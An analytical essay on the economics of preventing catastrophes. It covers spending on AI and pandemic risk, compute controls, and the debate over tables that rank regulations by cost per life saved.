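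### Several catastrophes at once

A government that accepts rough guesses can still choose badly if it evaluates catastrophes one at a time. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), imagine a society facing five catastrophes, each worth averting if it were the only one. The best policy may be to avert only three, and not necessarily the three with the highest benefit-cost ratios.

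In their model, each catastrophe would permanently reduce consumption. Write w for the share of consumption, now and forever, that society would give up to eliminate one catastrophe, and τ for the share that eliminating it would actually cost. For a single catastrophe, the test is whether w is greater than τ. For several, Martin and Pindyck convert the two shares into units of welfare:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1

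K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

With η above 1, society should eliminate whichever set of catastrophes gives the largest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s)

When society considers eliminating more than one catastrophe, the benefits are added together while the costs multiply. Suppose there are two identical catastrophes, η is 2, and society would give up 40 percent of its consumption to eliminate either one, but doing so would cost only 30 percent. For each catastrophe, the benefit B is then 0.67 and the cost K is 0.43. Doing nothing scores 1, eliminating one catastrophe scores 1.17 and eliminating both scores 1.14. Society should therefore eliminate only one, even though eliminating either passes the cost-benefit test on its own.

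The result is the same in shares of consumption. Society cannot give up 40 percent of its consumption twice without hardship, and under this formula it would give up at most 57 percent to eliminate both dangers. Eliminating the second danger therefore adds 17 percentage points of benefit but 21 points of cost, which is 30 percent of the remaining 70 percent.

If eliminating each catastrophe costs 0.3 percent of consumption and brings benefits of 0.4 percent, the interaction almost disappears and society should eliminate both catastrophes. An agency comparing ordinary safety rules can therefore ignore the interaction. It matters when one program would cost several percent of national income, as some economists have proposed for AI.

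### An ordinary cost-benefit test for catastrophes

One way to avoid infinite losses is to count only the people a catastrophe would kill and to value their lives as transport regulators do. Shulman and Thornley do this for the United States in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They leave out the people who would never be born because a policy based on counting them could justify extreme sacrifices that voters would reject. They still argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

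They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their probabilities come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17 percent for the century, or 1.85 percent for a decade if the risk is constant. The average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

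Shulman and Thornley then consider a package of measures, including vaccine prototypes, better laboratory safety, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, this reduction would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

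Several of these inputs are deliberately cautious. The calculation leaves out foreigners' lives and smaller disasters, and it treats all the money as spent at the start and all the benefit as arriving at the end. With a value of $11.8 million per life, a discount rate of 3 percent and a risk reduction of 0.5 points, which the authors think more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

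The weakest input is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. The authors ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit what is known about ours, and say it is plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They acknowledge that a full defense would need more space. The package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so it would fail their cautious test if it achieved half of what they assume. Their preferred figure of 0.5 points is a much bolder claim, since the package would have to remove more than a quarter of the total risk from AI, pandemics and nuclear war.

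Testing the whole package at once also hides large differences between its parts. Of the $319.6 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemize, $176.4 billion would continue biodefense programs from the 2023 federal budget. Another $122.4 billion would build and run a network that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's figures.

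On the cautious assumptions, the wastewater network has to reduce the probability of a global catastrophe this decade by about 1 in 5,300 to pay for itself, and the AI work has to reduce it by about 1 in 65,000. The AI work could therefore reduce the probability by about a twelfth as much as the network and still do as much good per dollar, though this doesn't show that it would succeed.

A separate argument for the pandemic measures does not depend on guesses about unprecedented events. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Reducing the annual probability of such a pandemic from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost. There is no comparable record for AI on which to base such a calculation.

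Some measures would be worth funding only if countries shared the cost. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion program that reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, the program would cost the United States more than it returned to Americans, but it would be worthwhile for a group of countries that split the cost.

### How much to spend on the risk from AI

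Jones (2025), a Stanford economist, applies the same kind of reasoning to AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). He chose 1 percent as a benchmark well below the median answers of 5 or 10 percent in a large survey of AI researchers. For comparison, he notes that the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent, though he doubts that this was the right amount.

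The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. A program that removes a tenth of it reduces a person's chance of death from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, so it is worth $10,000. If the program has a 50 percent chance of working, it is worth $5,000. Spread over ten years, that is $500 a year, or about 0.6 percent of GDP per person.

Jones derives a condition for the best amount to spend. Write m for the share of income that goes to reducing the risk:

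m / (1 − m) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years ($10 million) divided by annual consumption ($56,000), or about 180. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1 percent, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent.

The full model depends on how much spending reduces the risk. The baseline assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction that arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

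| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
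| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best budget is sometimes smaller when spending is more effective. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80 percent of the removable risk, the best budget is smaller than in the baseline, because less money is needed to reduce the risk.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values for the main inputs, including an initial risk from zero to 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, mostly those in which the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to a Stanford business school article on Jones's work (Gilson 2026).

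These results are hard to reconcile with the $10 million value Jones places on a life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. In the baseline, that spending reduces the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000, or a quarter of the cost.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones's equations measure spending in ten-year periods but set the value of a life at 180 years of consumption, without converting the years into periods. Under his test, spending is worthwhile only if its effectiveness multiplied by people's willingness to pay is above 1. He gets 3 for the baseline, but converting the years into periods gives 0.3, so the best amount to spend is zero. The simulations use the same equations, so their percentages are probably also much too high.

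The $100,000 figure does not depend on those equations and allows a simpler test. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, so it is worthwhile if it removes at least 8.5 percent of a 1 percent risk. With Jones's baseline effectiveness, it would remove only about 3.4 percent of that risk.

That effectiveness is a guess, however, and a pessimistic one for small budgets. It assumes that spending an entire year's GDP, around $30 trillion for the United States, would remove only a quarter of the risk. The first $10 billion could easily reduce the risk far more per dollar, since researchers would start with the most promising work. Evidence on what the first few billion dollars achieve would therefore help settle the question more than another estimate of the risk.

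Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI. In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he asked what risk of extinction would be worth accepting in return for much faster economic growth. If AI also helped people live longer, fairly large risks could be worth taking. Slowing AI down would then cost money and lead to more deaths, just as delaying a good medicine does.

### Working backwards from the cost

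Analysts can calculate the break-even probability of AI disasters rather than choose a probability, as others have done for aviation security. In *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (October 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, Brian Jackson and David Frelinger use this approach to ask what would have to be true for the benefits of preventing, limiting or responding to AI disasters to justify the cost.

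The answer depends heavily on the size of the loss. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes the scenarios in that report, which draw on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters and cost anything from millions of dollars to billions or more. In one real case, a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world and cost American firms more than $5 billion.

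Suppose a program costs $100 million a year and has an 80 percent chance of halving the expected loss from one kind of AI incident. If each incident costs $5 billion, as the CrowdStrike failure did, the program breaks even when the annual probability of an incident is 5 percent. If each costs $50 million, it breaks even at five incidents a year. For a disaster costing $1 trillion, it breaks even at an annual probability of 1 in 4,000.

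Small incidents happen often, so regulators can check the threshold for them against experience. Jackson expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life, as failures already are in other complex and tightly connected systems. No single incident in these scenarios would be a national catastrophe, but enough of them could offset much of the benefit of AI. A country that recovered quickly could end up better off than one that adopted the technology first. Another advantage of spending on recovery is that regulators can see within a few years whether it is working.

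The trillion-dollar case has no such record, and even the size of the loss is uncertain. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Officials would have to write down a scenario and add up the damage, so that others could challenge individual items, but the exercise would not estimate how likely the scenario is.

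For research on AI safety, the break-even method mostly shifts the disagreement from the size of the risk to how much the research would reduce it. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, $10 billion of AI work must reduce the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000 to justify its cost. Someone who thinks the risk this decade is 1 percent should therefore support the spending if it would remove about 1/650 of that risk. If they think the risk is 0.1 percent, the required share is 1/65. Many people who disagree about the danger could accept the program, but not those who think the research would achieve nothing, however high they think the risk is.

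### Why the cost of control rises

The discussion so far has assumed that a measure costs the same every year, but the cost of keeping a dangerous AI capability out of the wrong hands tends to rise because the capability itself gets cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2020 at a computing cost of at least $4.6 million. Two years later, Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

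*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) presents an economic framework for how falling costs affect government efforts to restrict access to a capability. People seek a capability when it is worth more to them than it costs to acquire. As the cost falls, more people seek it, and a government trying to restrict access has more people to monitor. Controls can therefore become less effective even if the policy doesn't change.

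Suppose 20 groups could afford a dangerous capability this year, the number doubles annually, and monitoring each group costs $1 million a year. An annual budget of $100 million is ample at first, but it can't cover the 160 groups that exist after three years or the 640 after five.

Export controls and rules on access to cloud computing delay acquisition of the capability by making it more expensive. At the pace of the GPT-3 example, a control that multiplied the cost by ten would cause a delay of about two years, because falling costs would offset the increase by then. If costs fell tenfold every year, the delay would be only one year. An assessment that assumed ten years of protection would overstate the control's benefit several times over.

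The value of the control then depends on how the government uses the time. Sytsma recommends using it to defend against the harm itself, especially by controlling the other things an attacker needs. To make a biological weapon, for example, a group needs materials and equipment as well as instructions, and the materials and equipment may stay scarce after the AI model has become cheap.

Bernardi and colleagues made a similar case two years earlier. They sort such defenses by whether they make harmful uses harder, stop an attempt from succeeding, or limit the damage afterward. For example, a company can defend against emails that trick employees into revealing passwords by hiding staff contact details, training people to spot the messages, and letting only a few employees open the most sensitive files. These steps help no matter who built the AI, and they don't restrict its useful applications.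 Their cost grows with the number of companies that need protecting, but not with the number of AI developers.

### Slowing down and spending on safety

Another way to gain time is for the leading companies to slow their own work, known in the field as pacing. Several economic models from 2026 cover what this would cost. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models a company that divides its computing power, or compute, among serving customers, research to make AI more capable, and research to make it safer. At full speed, the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent, and the company takes 18 months to develop AI that outperforms the top human experts.

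Extra compute for safety has to come from either serving customers or capability research. If it comes from serving customers, they get less service but AI develops on the same schedule. If it comes from capability research, development slows and safety researchers have more time before each new level of capability. The delay also has drawbacks, since customers wait longer for the finished technology and the world spends longer with each intermediate system.

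Gan distinguishes the danger of having a powerful system in use, which grows with every month it operates, from the danger of creating a more powerful one, which comes with each advance. Slowing development increases the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, so it reduces the total risk only if safety researchers use the extra time well.

In the main scenario, customers give up the equivalent of about 2.1 months of normal service over the 18 months, and the company spends most heavily on safety early on. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. The measure removes about half of the accumulated danger in both cases because the model assumes the same relationship between safety research and risk whatever the starting probability. The figures follow from that assumption and are not evidence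 that safety research works this well.

The answer about whether to take compute from customers or from capability research is more informative, because it depends partly on observable quantities. Taking it from customers loses less value if they would receive more than about 63.5 percent of compute once the company no longer needed capability research. If they would receive less, finishing the research sooner does not help them much, so little is lost by slowing it. Taking compute from research also becomes the better choice when research starts with a large enough share. Gan notes that at least 73 percent of one leading company's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts. That share is high enough to favor taking compute from capability research, even if customers could use all the compute that the research released.

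Gan represents rivals only by a deadline: no capability may arrive more than 12 months late. For a government, the threat of being overtaken may be the biggest drawback of slowing AI development. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States can accept this risk because its real advantage over China is about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months of research. That compute could also run large numbers of AI researchers and workers, helping the country regain speed later. One objection Parrack considers is that export controls might fail during the slowdown. If Sytsma is right that such controls delay rivals only for a limited time, a long slowdown is riskier than a short one.

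## Comparisons of what different regulations cost per life saved

Economic models of AI risk rely on guesses about how much a measure would reduce the danger. For older hazards, such as car crashes and workplace chemicals, American agencies have published estimates of what their rules cost and how many deaths they prevent. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers used these estimates to make tables ranking the rules by cost per life saved. Critics of regulation have cited the tables ever since as proof that governments spend safety money badly, while other scholars think they prove very little.

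### How to build a table

The basic calculation is a division:

Cost per life saved = (cost of the rule − its other benefits in money) / deaths prevented

If a rule costs $60 million a year, avoids $10 million of property damage and prevents 25 deaths, its net cost is $2 million per life saved. Both the cost and the number of deaths prevented depend on the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the rule. If a third of factories would have replaced a dangerous solvent anyway, the analyst should leave out both the costs and the lives saved at those factories.

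Many analysts count years of life instead of lives. Preventing the death of a 45-year-old who then lives to 80 saves 35 life-years, while doing the same for a 75-year-old saves five. Cancer mostly kills older people, so this method makes rules against carcinogens look more expensive compared with car safety rules.

Discounting often matters even more, because companies pay to control a carcinogen now but the cancers it would have caused may take decades to appear. At a discount rate of d, a death prevented t years from now counts as 1 / (1 + d)^t of a death prevented today. If a measure costs $1 million now and prevents one death in 30 years, the cost per life saved is $1 million without discounting, $2.4 million at 3 percent and $17.4 million at 10 percent.

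The usual argument for discounting lives is that analysts already discount costs. If they discounted only the costs, waiting would always look better, since a program that started next year would save as many lives for less in today's money. Economists call this the Keeler-Cretin paradox.

### Morrall's 44 rules

John Morrall compiled the best-known table, published in *A Review of the Record* (1986), while he was an economist at OMB. It covers the 44 federal rules for which he could find reasonably complete information. Agencies had adopted 26 of them, rejected eight and were still considering ten. Morrall counted 50 avoided hospital stays, or two avoided permanent disabilities, as one death prevented, and he discounted at 10 percent.

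He started from the agencies' forecasts and generally accepted their cost estimates, but he thought agencies tended to exaggerate how well their rules would work. For 12 rules he used estimates from published studies instead, and he often cut the assumed effectiveness of safety rules from 100 percent to about 50.

These are some of the results. The figures for the first four rules come from a reprint, *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved*.

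| Rule | Yearly risk of death to each person exposed | Cost per life saved (1984 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsible steering columns, 1967 | 7.7 in 100,000 | $100,000 |
| Fire protection in aircraft cabins, 1985 | 6.5 in 100 million | $200,000 |
| Automatic seat belts or airbags, 1984 | 9.1 in 100,000 | $300,000 |
| Chloroform and similar chemicals in drinking water, 1979 | 6 in 1 million | $300,000 |
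| Arsenic in workplaces, 1978 | 1 or 2 in 1,000 | More than $90 million |

An exposed worker's risk from arsenic was more than 10,000 times a passenger's risk from a cabin fire, but preventing a death from arsenic cost hundreds of times as much as preventing one from a cabin fire. Risks A and B differed in the same way. Morrall remarked that it could make sense for a government to regulate bee stings, which killed about 40 Americans a year, before heart attacks if it could prevent the stings cheaply.

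The median cost per life saved was $2 million for the adopted rules and $289 million for the rejected ones, so agencies were apparently already screening out many of the least cost-effective proposals. The most expensive rule, at $72 billion per life saved, was an OSHA proposal on formaldehyde. The adopted rules would save 5,381 lives a year, three-quarters of them through four rules on car design.

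Morrall also found that rules against cancer cost far more per life saved than rules against accidents. Excluding rejected rules, the median was $37.6 million for cancer and $500,000 for accidents. At those prices, $1 billion would save 27 people from cancer or 2,000 from accidents. He thought the law explained much of the difference, since safety statutes typically require "reasonable" or "practicable" measures, while several health statutes require nearly absolute protection.

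The table gives each rule's average cost per life saved, but part of an expensive rule can save lives at a lower cost. OSHA's proposal on explosive grain dust would have saved most of its lives at large export elevators, while most of its costs would have fallen on small rural elevators. OSHA could have lowered the cost per life saved by regulating only the large elevators.

### Five hundred ways to save a life

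Researchers at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis later built a much larger table that included medicine. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) gathered published estimates for 587 measures. Some saved more money than they cost, while the most expensive cost tens of billions of dollars per life-year saved. The median cost per life-year was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

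Tammy Tengs and the center's director, John Graham, then asked what a better division of the money could achieve. Their 1996 study used the 185 measures that had national figures for cost and effect. Experts estimated how widely each measure was already used, and the researchers hypothetically moved the money to those with the lowest cost per life-year.

Tengs described the results in a 1997 report for the National Center for Policy Analysis, an American think tank. The 185 measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 life-years. The best use of the same money would have saved 1,230,000 life-years. The difference amounted to about 60,200 additional lives a year.

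Screening black newborns for sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, was at the low extreme, at $236 per life-year saved, yet about a fifth of them were not screened. Phosphorus refineries spent $2.8 million a year on controlling radioactive emissions. These controls saved at most one life a decade and cost $5.4 million per life-year saved. Moving $45,000 from the refineries' controls to the screening would have gained 192 life-years.

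Most of the gain of 60,000 lives had little to do with regulation, although the figure became famous as a measure of bad regulation. In a separate calculation for 139 government rules, Tengs found that reallocating the $4.11 billion they cost would have raised the life-years saved from 94,000 to 211,000. That gain of 117,000 is less than a fifth of the total gain in life-years, or about 11,000 lives if the ratio of life-years to lives was the same.

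Medicine accounted for more than half of the 60,000 lives that reallocating money could have saved, according to Heinzerling (2002) in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*. Reallocating money among the EPA's own measures would have saved less than 2 percent of that total, or about 1,200 lives at most. Graham nevertheless told Congress that the country was committing "statistical murder" and cited the 60,000 lives as a reason to reform regulation.

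### Rules that never took effect

Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, had already examined Morrall's table rule by rule. In *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998), she pointed out that many of the most expensive rules had never taken effect. Agencies had rejected several of them because they would cost too much. Those rules should not count as regulatory failures, since the agencies did what critics of regulation wanted.

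The same problem affected the Harvard study. Of its 90 environmental measures, 79 were never in force. Thirty-one were bans on asbestos products. The EPA never imposed ten of these bans, and a court overturned the rest. Yet Tengs said the study had treated only 20 of all 185 measures as completely unused. The study must therefore have counted at least 59 environmental measures that were never in force as partly or fully in use. Heinzerling argued that it had reallocated money that nobody was spending.

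In *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, Tengs (2002) defended the study, saying that the experts she had consulted believed some companies were taking these precautions voluntarily. In *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response*, Heinzerling (2002) found it implausible that companies would volunteer for controls costing millions of dollars per life saved, and noted that Tengs still had not published the assumed rate for each measure.

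Heinzerling has the stronger argument, but it weakens the figure of 60,000 lives less than it seems to. Regulations accounted for only about $4 billion of the $21.4 billion. Even if none of that $4 billion had actually been spent, the researchers could still have reallocated the other $17 billion. According to Tengs, the last measures in the best portfolio cost about $600,000 per life-year, so removing $4 billion from it would lose roughly 10,000 of the 1,230,000 life-years. The objection is far more serious for claims about the EPA, because almost nine-tenths of the evidence on its measures concerned precautions it had never required.

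Some measures also appeared several times, with different estimates from different analysts, so readers can mistake a disagreement between analysts for a difference between rules. For arsenic emissions from glass plants, the larger table gives both $2.3 million and $51 million per life-year.

### Deaths prevented decades later

Most of the gap between Morrall's figures and the agencies' own came from his lower estimates of risk and his discounting. Heinzerling calculated that without these adjustments, all but two of the 44 rules would cost less than $5 million per life saved. OSHA's arsenic rule, for example, would prevent 11.7 deaths a year, which discounting reduced to about 0.35. A 10 percent discount rate produces that reduction if each death is about 37 years away. Other rates give very different results for the same delay.

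| Discount rate | Deaths the arsenic rule prevents a year, after discounting | Approximate cost per life saved (1984 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.7 | $3 million |
| 3% | 3.9 | $8 million |
| 7% | 1.0 | $33 million |
| 10% | 0.35 | More than $90 million |

When Morrall wrote, estimates of the value of a statistical life, based on what people would pay for safety, ranged from $400,000 to $9.7 million. The arsenic rule is therefore acceptable at a 3 percent discount rate if a life is valued at the top of this range, but clearly a waste of money at a 10 percent rate.

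John Donohue, in *Why We Should Discount the Views of Those Who Discount Discounting* (1999), accepted many of Heinzerling's other criticisms. By his account, they reduced the number of rules that cost too much from Morrall's 22 to 11, and only a discount rate of zero reduced it further, to two. Donohue thought that a rate of 10 percent was too high but zero was indefensible, and that Heinzerling exaggerated the value of the rules as much as Morrall had exaggerated their wastefulness.

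In *Discounting Life*, Heinzerling answered that the weight of a future death depends on people's moral commitments to one another, not on financial returns. She also rejected the Keeler-Cretin paradox as a reason to discount, since an agency cannot wait 30 years and then prevent cancers from today's exposure. That is a good reply to the claim that agencies would otherwise postpone everything, but it does not settle how to divide money between a seat belt rule that saves people this year and an arsenic rule that saves people in 2060.

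Discount rates matter even more for distant catastrophes. Heinzerling pointed out that at the 5 percent rate in the Harvard study, a billion deaths 500 years from now count for less than one death today. Few people would accept that conclusion, but it is a weaker argument against using a low rate over 30 years.

### Benefits the tables leave out

Heinzerling criticized the Harvard study for leaving out the nonfatal harms of toxic chemicals, such as nerve and lung damage, and their harm to wildlife. The study also left out deaths that nobody had quantified, which for toxic substances often meant deaths from every cause except cancer. Tengs replied that medical and safety measures have uncounted benefits too. Heinzerling agreed, but noted that motorcycle helmets, for example, have no benefits for ecosystems.

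For the median toxic control to match the median injury measure, the benefits left out of the comparison would have to be worth more than $2.7 million for every life-year it saved. A rule that protects many children from brain damage might have benefits that large, but a rule that barely changes anyone's exposure would not.

Some environmental rules are good value. The drinking water rule was among the cheapest per life saved in Morrall's table, and reducing fine particles accounted for more than half of the calculated benefits of federal regulation over a decade, according to The American Prospect's *Cost Benefit Boomerang*.

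Fairness is harder to include, because dividing total cost by total lives saved doesn't show who benefits or who pays. Counting life-years gives less weight to old and sick people, who have fewer years left to save. Tengs argued that five extra years count the same for a young person as for an old one, but most people with only five years left are old or very ill. Estimates of cancer risk also come largely from studies of white male workers, so they may understate the danger to children and other more vulnerable people. From the opposite political side, Thomas (2012) argues in *Regressive Effects of Regulation* that health and safety rules cost low-income households heavily.

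### What is left of the tables

In 2003 Morrall published an update covering 76 rules that agencies had issued between 1967 and 2001. He said most of the specific criticism rested on mistakes and misrepresentations. The cost per life saved still varied widely, and was still lower for rules against accidents and heart disease than for rules against cancer. By covering only issued rules, he answered the objection about rules that never took effect, but not the objections about discounting and missing benefits.

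The cost per life saved varies widely even in the agencies' figures. If nearly all the rules in the first table cost between $100,000 and $5 million per life saved, the most expensive still cost 50 times as much as the cheapest. A government that could move money between them would save more lives. But the claims that typical rules cost absurd amounts and that regulators kill 60,000 people a year do not hold up.

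Such comparisons can also favor new regulation. In *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics*, Graham (2008) argued that economic analysis often protects or advances valuable safety rules, drawing on his time as head of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews federal rules.

### Predicted and actual costs

Morrall corrected the agencies' estimates of benefits but mostly kept their estimates of costs. If agencies overestimate costs, his figures for cost per life saved are too high. Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson tested whether agencies do so in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000) by comparing forecasts for 28 rules with later assessments. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

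An agency can overestimate a regulation's total cost and still estimate its cost per life saved correctly. Suppose it expects 1,000 factories to spend $1 million each and prevent 100 deaths, at $10 million per life saved. If only 600 factories comply, the total cost is 40 percent lower than expected, but the rule prevents only 60 deaths, so the cost per life saved is still $10 million. If all 1,000 factories comply and each spends 40 percent less than expected, the total cost falls by the same amount, but the cost per life saved falls to $6 million.

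Harrington and his colleagues found that errors of the first kind were common. For EPA and OSHA rules, forecasts of unit cost, such as the cost per factory, were too low about as often as they were too high. Forecasts were consistently too high for rules that used economic incentives, such as permits that companies can trade. The American acid rain program, for example, cost far less than expected, partly because the forecasts ignored the new technology it would encourage, as the Center for Progressive Reform's *Heinzerling Calls Out Misleading Cost Claims on Environmental Regulations* points out.

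Later reviews also examined benefits. In 2005 OMB looked at 47 rules and concluded that agencies tended to overestimate both costs and benefits, especially benefits. Harrington reviewed 61 rules a year later and found that agencies overestimated both, with no clear bias in the ratio between them. Total costs therefore tend to be lower than forecast, but this is not a good reason to reduce every estimate of cost per life saved. Errors of this size would rarely move a rule from the bottom of Morrall's table to the top.

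### Can an expensive rule cost lives?

Richer people tend to live longer, partly because they can afford safer cars and better medical care. A rule that makes people poorer may therefore cause some deaths while preventing others. In 1990 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney used differences in death rates between income groups to estimate how large a loss would cause one death. OIRA later used a figure of $7.5 million per death.

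The Heritage Foundation's *Can We Save Even More Lives?* applied the estimate of one death per $7.5 million in regulatory costs to a rule on radioactive waste from uranium mills. The rule cost $71.6 million per life saved, so by that estimate it would cause about ten deaths for every life saved, a net loss of nine.

Later estimates make the effect look smaller. Randall Lutter, John Morrall and Kip Viscusi put the loss that causes one death at about $15 million in 1999, taking into account that poorer people smoke and drink more. Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, arrived at about $109 million. Their method uses what people are willing to pay for safety:

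Loss that causes one death = value of a statistical life / share of each extra dollar that people spend on health and safety

If a statistical life is worth $10 million and people spend ten cents of each extra dollar on health and safety, a loss of $100 million reduces that spending by $10 million, enough to cause one death. If the uranium rule's cost per life saved is in dollars of about 1990, it comes to roughly $130 million in 2015 dollars. On this estimate, the rule would cause slightly more than one death for each life it saved, instead of ten.

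Keeney's approach probably overstates the effect because income and health are linked in other ways. Illness reduces earnings, and education tends to improve both income and health. Death rates also often fall during recessions, as the economist Christopher Ruhm found in the 1990s, partly because people drive less. Ackerman (2006), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Regulatory Costs*, used this evidence against the idea that deregulation saves lives. But recessions are temporary, and a lasting loss of income could still harm health. Nobody has shown convincingly that the cost of regulation raises the death rate by a measurable amount.

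Even if the effect is real, it adds little to an ordinary cost-benefit test. A rule that costs $109 million per life saved already fails a test that values a life at $14.2 million. The argument matters mainly when a law forbids an agency from weighing lives against money, because both sides of the comparison are then measured in lives.

### Harms without a record

Motor vehicle accidents killed more than 50,000 Americans in 1979, according to figures in Morrall's article. Investigators could see what had killed them and compare cars with and without a new steering column. A few years of accident records would show whether an agency's forecast was badly wrong.

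Suppose a safety rule for a new technology, such as advanced AI, costs $100 million a year and is meant to prevent an accident that would kill 100,000 people. If it lowers the annual probability of the accident by 1 in 10,000, it saves ten lives a year on average, at $10 million each. If it lowers the probability by 1 in a million, each life saved costs $1 billion. The rule could rank near either end of a list of regulations by cost per life saved, and ten years without an accident would provide almost no evidence of which estimate was right. Aviation security has a similar problem because attacks are so rare.

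Costs are also harder to forecast for a technology that changes every few months. The price of testing an AI model could fall quickly, or companies could move to a design that the test doesn't cover, so a ranking based on last year's prices might already be wrong.

Tables of cost per life saved leave out measures that nobody can quantify, and even established regulation has many of these. In *Three Myths about Federal Regulation*, McLaughlin and Mulligan (2020) call it a myth that most federal rules come with estimates of costs or benefits. *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2015) discusses the same difficulty in finance, where regulators often cannot get the knowledge the calculation needs. For a new technology, the easiest measures to include may be those against small, familiar harms, such as minor injuries from delivery robots. An agency that funded only the measures it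 could rank would then neglect the largest dangers because it had no figures for them.

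## Field experiments on where inspectors should go

Tables of cost per life saved give a single figure for each rule. Once a rule is in force, the agency still has to decide which firms to inspect, a choice known as targeting. The evidence on targeting is unusually good because some agencies have chosen some of their inspections at random, which lets researchers compare firms selected for inspection with similar firms that were not.

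### The chance of being caught

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that offenders weigh what they stand to gain against what they expect to lose. A firm that cares only about money will then comply when

Chance of being caught × penalty > gain from violating

Suppose a firm saves $50,000 by skipping a safety measure and would pay $200,000 if caught. It complies only if the chance of being caught is above 25 percent. If an agency visits 1 percent of firms a year and its inspectors notice the violation four times out of five, it has a 0.8 percent chance of catching a given violator. The penalty would then have to exceed $6.25 million for the firm to comply.

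Raising the penalty is the cheapest response, but no firm can pay more than it owns, and courts may refuse to impose ruinous fines for small offenses. Spreading inspections evenly can waste them. Suppose 100 identical firms will comply only if their chance of being caught is at least 25 percent, and the agency can make 20 inspections a year that never miss a violation. An even spread gives each firm a 20 percent chance of being caught and deters nobody. If the agency announced that it would inspect only firms from a group of 79, the chance for each firm in that group would rise to just over 25 percent and all 79 would comply. Real firms differ in what they gain from violating, so compliance would change more gradually.

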